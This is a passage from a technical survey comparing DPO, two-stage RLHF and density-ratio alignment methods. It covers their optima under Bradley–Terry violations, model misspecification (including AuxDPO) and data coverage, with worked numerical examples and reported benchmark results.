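Its optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ)) × π*^(γ/(β+γ)), a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the ideal one. Lowering β now moves the optimum towards π*, which it equals at β = 0, instead of towards a single response. In the usual example with γ = 1, the three responses have optimal probabilities of 0.250, 0.320 and 0.430 at β = 1, and 0.111, 0.262 and 0.627 at β = 0.1.

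The paper also proves a 1/n bound for this objective, further assuming that the policy class can represent every policy the reward models imply. In this bound, the coverage coefficient multiplies the size of the reward-model class but not that of the policy class. *Beyond RLHF* presents this as the first theoretical explanation of why RLHF often outperforms DPO. However, the explanation compares two upper bounds, and the reference-free method may do better than its bound. The explanation also requires the class of reward models to be much smaller than the class of policies. Both bounds go to zero with unlimited data, so any advantage is in how fast the methods converge.

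The correction made little difference in practice. The entropy term raised the win rate of Reddit post summaries against human-written ones from 72.0% to 73.0% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 82.0% to 84.0% for one with 6.9 billion. The standard deviation across three runs was about one percentage point.

The framework provides a single target for judging both preference-likelihood training and RLHF, but it assumes that raters' choices depend on the ideal probabilities through a known γ. Developers cannot check the value of γ from the data. If the true γ is 2 and a developer uses 1, training converges to probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 instead of the ideal 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506, and collecting more comparisons does not correct the error.

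One might hope to check π* by some other means, for example by taking it to be the distribution of answers that people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that preference training rarely leads there. Writing p_H for the distribution of human answers, they prove that the KL-regularised optimum equals p_H only if

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_H(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+c(x)$$

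where c(x) depends only on the prompt. If the reference policy already matches human answers, the reward must be the same for every response, and any real preference moves the policy away. For instance, if people gave answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimum at β = 1 would be at a KL divergence of 0.327 from them.

To test whether real preferences meet the condition, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on human-written answers from a different source. They scored each response by how much more likely fine-tuning had made it. This score almost always ranked a human answer above one from the original model. On three preference datasets, though, it agreed only weakly with the raters, and among responses of similar length the agreement fell to chance or below. *Beyond RLHF* can still define π* as an ideal assistant rather than a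 typical writer, but nobody has samples from an ideal assistant to test the assumption with.

### Are DPO and RLHF only conditionally equivalent?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the original DPO derivation hides an assumption. They hold that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. In terms of the reference policy, this requires

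$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\;>\;-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

When the condition fails, they argue, RLHF still converges to the KL-regularised optimum, while DPO merely increases the policy's advantage over the reference.

In an example with two responses, the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.95, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The left side of the condition is then −2.94 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum multiplies the preferred response's odds of 1 to 19 by e, which raises its probability to 0.125.

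For DPO, 73.1% of labels favour the preferred response. Writing h for the gap between the implicit rewards, the average loss is

$$-0.731\log\sigma(h)-0.269\log\sigma(-h)$$

and its minimum is at h = 1. The odds are again e/19 and the probability is again 0.125. The two methods have the same optimum even though the condition fails. DPO's derivation replaces a difference in rewards with a difference in log ratios, and this identity holds whichever response the optimum makes more likely.

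The example shows that this shared optimum can conflict with raters' preferences, since most raters prefer a response that the optimal policy gives only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one in such cases, and describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their objection therefore applies to the KL-regularised objective as much as to DPO.

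They also argue that DPO can get stuck while the preferred response is still less likely than the other, because the gradient weakens as training proceeds. In the example, the weight on a pair labelled with the majority falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With β = 0.1 it would still be 0.43 then. A weaker gradient slows training but doesn't stop it, and with these raters the policy should stop at 0.125 anyway. When the labels are unanimous, DPO does go past the optimum for any finite reward, but this happens whether or not the reference policy satisfies the condition.

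A developer who wants the policy to rank responses as raters do has to change the objective. In the example, any β below 0.34 makes the preferred response more likely than the other. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds constraints to the RLHF objective for this purpose. Requiring the preferred response to have a probability of at least 0.5 would lower the KL-regularised objective from 0.08 to −0.33. The drop comes from moving away from the reference policy, so it should concern only developers who have reason to trust that policy's probabilities.

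### When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

The results so far assume Bradley–Terry preferences, which can fail even if every individual rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the responses differently:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of three rewards can reproduce this cycle. When raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, because each one wins half of its comparisons overall. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.693, whereas predicting the true probabilities would give 0.637.

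When rewards are equal, DPO and two-stage RLHF both return the reference policy. Neither recovers the raters' preference probabilities, even with unlimited data.

The limit also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits both sets of labels perfectly and puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C to A.

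Pooling raters can produce preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model even when they contain no cycle. Suppose half the raters have rewards of 0, 0 and 4 for A, B and C, the other half have rewards of 0, 4 and 4, and each half follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Overall, 74% of raters prefer B to A and 74% prefer C to B. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches those two rates would predict that 89% prefer C to A, but the true figure is 98%.

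Two different populations of raters can also produce the same pairwise data. If all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common, raters split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half of them rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Rankings of all three responses would show that everyone in the second population puts B in the middle, but pairwise totals do not. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise comparisons are not enough.

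One alternative is to drop rewards and define the target directly by pairwise wins. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the cyclic example, that policy gives each response a probability of one third. The Bradley–Terry methods instead leave a reference policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 unchanged, and a policy that always answers C would beat it 53% of the time.

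### Density-ratio methods

Another group of methods is claimed to be consistent without any model of how raters compare responses. One is DDRO, introduced in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025). The paper argues that DPO and RLHF are not guaranteed to converge to what people want when the Bradley–Terry model fails. DDRO learns from single responses that raters marked as good or bad, and its target is p⁺(y|x), the distribution of responses marked good.

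Bayes' rule shows what this target is. Let q(x, y) be the probability that a rater approves of response y, and t(x) the overall approval rate for the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Then

$$p^+(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,q(x,y)}{t(x)}$$

One could sample from p⁺ by generating responses from the reference policy and keeping only those that raters approve. p⁺ is also the KL-regularised optimum for the reward log q with β = 1, so it doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but it still depends on the reference policy. With the usual reference policy and approval rates of 20% for A, 50% for B and 80% for C, p⁺ is 0.244, 0.366, 0.390. No response can become more than 1/t times as likely as before. If raters approve half of all responses (t = 0.5), an excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times will appear at most twice in a thousand.

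Higuchi and Suzuki reach this target through the ratio g = p⁻/p⁺, where p⁻ is the distribution of responses marked bad. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two, π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻, with the same t for every prompt. The ratio that corresponds to a candidate policy is then

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{1-t}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and training minimises

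$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big]$$

This is the loss of a classifier that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Like the logistic loss for pairs, it is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. Here that happens when g_θ = p⁻/p⁺, and therefore when π_θ = p⁺.

Their theorem bounds the average squared difference between the learned probabilities and p⁺, and if the policy class contains p⁺, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. It assumes finitely many prompts and responses, and ratios that stay within a bounded range. The bound includes a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability under p⁺. If p⁺ spreads evenly over a million responses, this factor is 10¹². The error measure is also weak at this scale. A policy that never gives any of those million responses has an average squared error of only 10⁻¹²,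 whereas the KL divergence in *Beyond RLHF* would be infinite.

Supervised fine-tuning on the approved responses alone also converges to p⁺ if the policy class contains it, because maximum likelihood recovers the distribution that its examples come from. This requires neither a Bradley–Terry model nor a constant approval rate. The case for DDRO must therefore be that rejected responses help it learn p⁺ from less data, which the theorem does not show.

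DDRO does not recover cyclic preferences either. To apply it to preference pairs, Higuchi and Suzuki split each pair and mark the winner as good and the loser as bad, so p⁺ becomes the distribution of winners. In the cyclic example, suppose the reference policy supplies both responses in each pair and gives each response a probability of one third. Every response then wins half the time, so the distribution of winners equals the reference policy, which is also what DPO returns. In the Bradley–Terry example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the winners of pairs drawn from the reference policy have the distribution 0.355, 0.342, 0.304. DDRO would converge to this distribution, so A would still be the most likely response even though raters like it least.

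The original loss was unstable in practice. As π_θ approaches its upper limit of π_ref/t, the ratio g_θ approaches zero, and the term for bad responses grows without limit. Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and applied log σ to each response's loss to control them. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that the consistency theorem does not cover the altered loss. The change moves the minimum. For a single response whose true ratio is 0.8, the altered loss is lowest at a fitted ratio of 0.5, and for any true ratio of 2 or more it keeps falling as the fitted ratio grows.

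Takahashi and colleagues instead estimate p⁺/π_ref. Under the mixture assumption, this ratio cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the constant approval rate. The weight on each response's gradient then stays between −1 and 1, and the factor 1/m² disappears from the error bound. Their theorem still needs conditions that the logistic version meets only if the policy's probability ratios stay bounded and away from zero.

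Both methods assume that the approval rate is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose that on a hard prompt the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, and raters approve only that answer. The target p⁺ always gives the good answer. If a developer sets α to 0.5, the average approval rate over all prompts, the method of Takahashi and colleagues converges to giving it only about 26% of the time, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that approval rates may vary across prompts in both their datasets, but found that changing α had little effect on their results.

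They compared their method with DPO on one of these datasets, which has 6,750 preference pairs. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length:

| Model | DPO | DDRO | Relative density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 7.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 12.4% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 10.1% | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 16.0% | 17.3% | 17.1% |

DPO did better on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. DDRO, whose practical loss has no consistency guarantee, scored about the same as the method with such a guarantee. On the other dataset, which has only one labelled response per prompt, the relative density ratio outperformed DDRO, for example scoring 17.3% against 15.7% with the 8B Llama model.

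## What happens when the model cannot represent the optimal policy

The proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum assumes *realizability*, meaning that the optimal policy π* is in the network's *policy class*, the set of distributions the network can produce with some setting of its parameters. If π* is outside this class, the model is *misspecified*, and the two methods can converge to different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

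### Where the derivation needs every distribution

The formula behind DPO, π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, comes from a maximisation that can set the probability of each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy class *tabular*, because it amounts to a table with one entry for every prompt and response. In a network, each parameter affects the probabilities of many responses, so the best policy the network can represent generally doesn't satisfy the formula. The policy's implicit reward then differs from the reward r that it maximises.

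Strictly, DPO needs only a policy class that contains π*, not the whole table. Nobody can check whether a language model meets this condition. A network with 8 billion parameters cannot match an arbitrary reward on 10^470 possible responses, but it may come close for the rewards that people actually have.

A larger network can help with this problem but not with preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how poorly the policy class approximates the necessary scores, and it shrinks as the class grows. The second measures how badly the preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, and it depends only on the raters.

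### DPO as a weighted projection

The only part of the average DPO loss that training can reduce is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. Over a whole dataset, these divergences add up, and each pair counts as often as raters compared it. Gopalan and colleagues therefore write DPO's solution as

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r}(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,P_{\hat r}(y\succ y')\Big)$$

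where r is the true reward, n(y, y') is the number of comparisons of y with y', and 𝓡 is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto 𝓡, picking the nearest point under a distance that depends on the counts.

If 𝓡 contains the true reward, the distance is zero for every pair and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better usually means fitting another worse, and the counts determine the compromise. This compromise doesn't depend on how good the resulting policy is. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about several other preference objectives. When the policy class is only approximately right, each objective should lead to its own best fit to the preferences, which may not be the policy closest to the optimum.

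### An example with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta(a_1),\;\pi_\theta(a_2),\;\pi_\theta(a_3)\;\propto\;e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1$$

With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. Every policy in the class therefore gives a₃ an implicit reward exactly halfway between those of the other two responses, although a₃'s true reward is below both of theirs.

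Suppose raters compare only a₁ with a₃. The true rewards of a₁ and a₃ differ by 1, and the policy can match that gap only with θ = 1. This puts a₁ above a₃ as intended, but also pushes a₂, the best response, below a₃. The table shows the policy that DPO reaches for this and other sets of comparisons, assuming unlimited Bradley–Terry labels in the stated proportions.

| Comparisons | θ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
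|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Only a₁ with a₃ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| a₁ with a₃ ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Only a₂ with a₃ | −2 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Best policy in the class | about −1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

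The last row comes from maximising the true KL-regularised objective over θ directly, without using preferences. Two-stage RLHF would reach the same result if its reward model were accurate. That condition fails when raters compare only a₁ with a₃, because the data then contain no information about a₂'s reward. The ten-to-one dataset gives a fairer comparison because it includes every pair. A reward model that can score each response freely recovers the true reward gaps from it, but DPO still ends up worse than the reference policy. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once raters compare a₁ with a₃ more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

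In the failing cases, the best response loses probability and a worse one gains it. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this is more extreme than likelihood displacement, in which the gap between the two responses still widens in the right direction. The cause is also different, because the bad policy here is the exact minimum of the loss, while displacement can depend on the path an optimiser takes.

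The proof covers large β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference that implicit rewards are nearly linear in the parameters. In this small family, the implicit rewards are exactly linear apart from the shared constant. When raters compare only a₁ with a₃, DPO therefore gives θ = 1/β and the expected reward falls below 2 for every β.

It is unclear how much this matters for large models. A large model may fit nearly every label on 60,000 recorded pairs and still be unable to match people's preferences over all the responses it might write.

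### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It uses the fact that a restricted policy cannot respond to every difference in reward. Near the reference policy, adding an offset δ(y) to the reward of each response leaves the best policy in the class unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]=0$$

In the example, this holds whenever a₁ and a₂ have the same offset. Raising θ moves probability from a₂ to a₁, so an equal bonus for both gives no reason to change θ.

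AuxDPO adds such offsets to the implicit rewards in the DPO loss and fits them together with the policy. At θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The implicit rewards and offsets together can fit every pair exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues report θ = −0.50 for both the ten-to-one data and the balanced data.

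This is better than DPO's 0.40 and −0.43, but short of the best value of about −1, because the condition on the offsets is exact only for small changes to the policy. The guarantee for AuxDPO also assumes a large β. The method also cannot make up for missing comparisons. If raters compare only a₁ with a₃, then for any θ there are offsets that fit the data.

For language models, AuxDPO learns one offset for each recorded response and replaces the exact condition with a penalty. When a model has many more trainable parameters than there are recorded responses, the gradients of those responses are usually linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the condition on the recorded data. To avoid this solution, the large-model version applies the penalty one batch at a time and adds a small term that encourages nonzero offsets. The offsets might then help for a reason other than the geometry,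 such as by absorbing noise in the labels. Comparing this version with one trained with unconstrained offsets would show how much the geometry contributes.

The reported gains are large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback or on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. They then measured how often the model's own answers to held-out MMLU-Pro questions were correct:

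| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

Models trained with AuxDPO also gave the better of two responses a higher probability more often than models trained with DPO did, in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The three models tested had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

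If misspecification is the cause, AuxDPO should help most when the policy is most restricted. To test this, Gopalan and colleagues trained only part of each network. AuxDPO had a clear lead when they trained just the last block or a small adapter inside it, but it also kept a lead when they trained every parameter. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs with AuxDPO, compared with 29 GiB with DPO.

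### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

A reward model can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) compares the two methods according to whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains π*. It assumes exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons of pairs sampled from the reference policy, and evaluates each policy by its KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

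| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π\*** | Both methods reach π* | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win, and they tie if the two classes match |

When both classes contain their targets, only the route to the optimum differs. Online DPO, which labels new pairs from the current policy during training, can follow nearly the same route as RLHF. Write Δr for the true reward gap between two responses, Δr̂ for the implicit one, and Δ∇ for the difference between their log-probability gradients. The update directions are

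$$\text{RLHF: } \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\Delta\nabla\,(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)\big],\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\Delta\nabla\,(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))\big]$$

Both updates move the implicit reward gaps towards the true ones. They differ in that the preference-likelihood update uses a logistic function, which flattens large gaps, and in where their pairs come from.

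The PILAF sampling scheme corrects for both differences. It draws pairs from the current policy but weights each pair's probability by 1/σ′(Δr̂), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Relative to its probability under the policy, a pair with an implicit gap of 3 then appears 5.5 times as often as a pair with no gap. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the gradient of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows or the implicit reward fits less well.

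### When only the reward class is adequate

If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class, so DPO cannot do better. DPO can do worse because its updates weight pairs differently. A restricted policy has to compromise between pairs, and RLHF weights each pair by how often the current policy would produce it. At θ = −1 in the example, the pair (a₁, a₃) gets only 9% of the weight because the policy rarely answers a₁. DPO on recorded data keeps the dataset's weights.

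Online DPO can help. In the example, if raters compare pairs from the current policy, training settles at θ ≈ −0.87, where the objective is 2.152, close to the best possible 2.154. But Shi and colleagues prove that fresh pairs do not always help, even with PILAF sampling.

Their counterexample uses the same one-parameter family, with θ between −2 and 2, β = 1 and true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The policy can reduce the probability of the bad response a₃ only by favouring one of the two good responses over the other. Raters are indifferent between those two, so the preference loss penalises favouring either. DPO and online DPO therefore stay at the uniform policy, where the RLHF objective is 8. Under RLHF, both good responses earn the same reward, so the policy can favour either one, and the objective reaches 9.93 at θ = 2 or θ = −2.

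At θ = 0, the exact RLHF gradient is also zero because the two directions are equally good. A policy-gradient run that starts from the reference policy would therefore need sampling noise to move it to either side.

### When the reward model falls short

The advantage reverses, in favor of DPO, when the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent the true reward. In one example, three responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model must score a₃ halfway between the other two. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so two-stage RLHF returns the uniform reference policy. DPO reaches the optimal policy π*, which at β = 1 lowers the probability of a₃ from 0.333 to 0.155.

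A reward model could be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true reward, when it is much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. Whether the smaller model is misspecified depends on how complicated the true reward is, not just on the number of parameters.

When neither class is adequate, the result depends on how they fall short. If the reward class is identical to the set of implicit rewards, both methods fit the same function to the same labels and reach the same policy. Online DPO can then outperform both. Shi and colleagues show this with the one-parameter family and rewards of 24, 12 and 0. On pairs from the uniform reference policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF both stop at θ ≈ 0.76, where the objective is about 15.6. They stop there because raising a₁ above a₃ also pushes a₂ below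 a₃, although raters prefer a₂. As an online policy moves towards a₁, it produces fewer comparisons of a₂ with a₃, so those comparisons have less weight in the loss. Training reaches θ = 2 and an objective of 20.3.

In this comparison, online DPO gets labels on its own new responses, while two-stage RLHF keeps using a reward model fitted once, on the reference policy's responses. The gain is therefore evidence for collecting new labels during training, but it provides little evidence about whether to use those labels to update the policy directly or to refit the reward model.

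If one class contains the other but both are inadequate, either method can produce the better policy. A richer reward class doesn't guarantee a better result, because training a restricted policy on a reward that fits the preferences better can still produce a worse policy.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a response-safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward, which let them compute exact preference probabilities. They then trained policies with online DPO and a form of RLHF on 10,000 prompts, using three random seeds for each experiment.

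They created the different conditions by restricting what they trained:

- The strong policy trained all its parameters, while the weak one kept the first half of its blocks frozen.
- The strong reward was the harmlessness model itself. The weak one was a copy of the fine-tuned GPT-2 in which they trained only the last block and a new output layer.

The results matched the theory. RLHF did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, while online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a strong policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly poor reward model. For the case where both were strong, they tested rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage when the factor was 4. This agrees with their result that online DPO departs further from the RLHF objective as the range of rewards grows.

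The weak-reward tests favour online DPO for a reason besides capacity, because it received exact preference probabilities from the harmlessness model, whereas the weak reward model learned from the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. The weak reward model's errors could therefore come from those different labels as well as from its frozen layers. Fitting it to the harmlessness model's preferences would separate the two causes.

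The experiments also replaced PPO with a regression. For pairs from the current policy, the loss is the squared difference between the true and implicit reward gaps. Its gradient points in the same direction as the RLHF update above, so the runs still compare the two objectives, but they don't test the stability of policy-gradient training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were small and involved little tuning.

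### Why a token-by-token policy has a harder target

A reward model can read a finished response and give it one score. A language model has to choose its first token before the rest of the response exists, so the optimal choice depends on what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues express this by writing the optimal policy one token at a time:

$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\,\exp\big(q^*(x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big)$$

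If y_t ends the response, q* is the reward of the whole response. Otherwise, it is a soft average over the next token s:

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\sum_{s}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s|x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\big(q^*(x,y_{\le t},s)/\beta\big)$$

The average gives extra weight to continuations with high rewards, especially when β is small.

Suppose each response has two tokens and the reference policy starts with "a" or "b" equally often. Every response that starts with "b" has a reward of 1. A response that starts with "a" has a reward of 3 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy picks the right second token after "a" 10% of the time and β = 1, the value of starting with "a" is log(0.1e³ + 0.9) = 1.07, and the optimal policy starts with "a" 52% of the time. If the reference policy picked the right token 50% of the time, that value would be 2.36 and the optimal policy would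 start with "a" 80% of the time. The reward model would not need to change, because the rewards of the finished responses are the same in both cases.

The policy's target thus depends on the reward, the reference policy and β. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, and that this explains why small reward models can work acceptably while a policy cannot be too small. They also prove that DPO can need more comparisons than reward-model fitting when the reward depends on only a few features.

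The policy in two-stage RLHF must also represent these values to reach its optimum, but two-stage RLHF avoids estimating the reward through a network that may be unable to represent them. The values are not always much harder to represent than the reward. For example, if only the last token affects the reward and earlier tokens don't change the chance of a good ending, all the earlier tokens have the same value.

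Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a further reason not to assume that a harder target means worse judgement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, Pythia-1B, on the same data, to recognise routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not generate a single correct route.

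Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit rewards on ordinary preference data mainly to poor generalisation. Raising a response's implicit reward means making its particular tokens more probable, which may do nothing for a paraphrase's score or even lower it. An explicit reward model scores a hidden representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same answer. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models usually ranked paraphrased and translated responses more accurately, but the implicit ones did as well or better on maths and code.

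## Which responses the preference data must cover

*Coverage* is the extent to which the compared responses include those that the target or trained policy would produce. DPO needs coverage because its loss depends only on responses that appear in a preference pair. Even if the network is large enough and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the loss does not determine the probabilities of other responses.

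### A response nobody compares

This example uses the usual responses A, B and C, with β = 1, and adds a worthless response D, which the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. Raters compare A, B and C any number of times but never see D.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | below 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
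| D at 10% | 0.161 | 0.263 | 0.476 | 0.100 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| D at 90% | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.900 | 0.51 | 5.92 |

All three policies keep the same ratios between A, B and C, so they predict the same preferences and reach the lowest possible loss. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way, and the resulting policy will also minimise the loss.

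A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples removes this freedom. If about one sample in ten is D, each of those samples adds log(0.1/0.001) = 4.6 to the KL estimate. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.1 raises the three losses by 0.03, 0.07 and 0.59, so the intended optimum now has the lowest loss of the three. The penalty requires no label for D, but it also doesn't depend on D's quality, so it would penalize an excellent D just as much.

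### A strong condition and a weaker one

The strong condition bounds a probability ratio for every policy in the class Π:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{glo}}\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

Here the compared responses come from the reference policy. In the example, C_glo is 1,000 if the class includes a policy that always answers D. For text, C_glo is too large to be useful. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30.

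*Beyond RLHF* uses a weaker, generalised coefficient, which compares errors instead of probabilities. Let e_π(x, y) be the error in the reward that policy π implies for a response, minus the average error over the distribution μ of compared responses. The coefficient is the smallest C for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^*}\big[e_\pi(x,y)^2\big]\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[e_\pi(x,y)^2\big]\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

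A policy that is accurate on the compared responses must then be fairly accurate on the responses the target policy would give. This can hold even when the probability ratio is infinite, because a network uses the same parameters for all responses.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a family of policies for which comparisons between two responses also determine the relative score of a third. The score of y₂ always lies halfway between the scores of y₁ and y₃, so if raters compare only y₁ with y₂, the gap between those two fixes the position of y₃. When y₁ and y₂ appear equally often and the target policy always produces y₃, the generalised coefficient is 9, although the data never contain y₃.

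Suppose the true rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ in this family are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 1, DPO trained only on comparisons of y₁ with y₂ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Both compared responses become less likely, while the probability of y₃, the unseen best response, doubles. Song and colleagues offer this kind of extrapolation as a reason DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. However, the extrapolation depends on the assumption behind it. If y₃ had a true reward of 0, the comparisons would look the same and training would still give y₃ two thirds of the probability.

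### The separation between offline and online methods

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs the strong condition while two-stage RLHF can manage with less. Their argument begins with a bound on how far RLHF can move. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The optimised policy does at least as well on its objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty and an expected reward of at least −R. Since no policy can have an expected reward above R,

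$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

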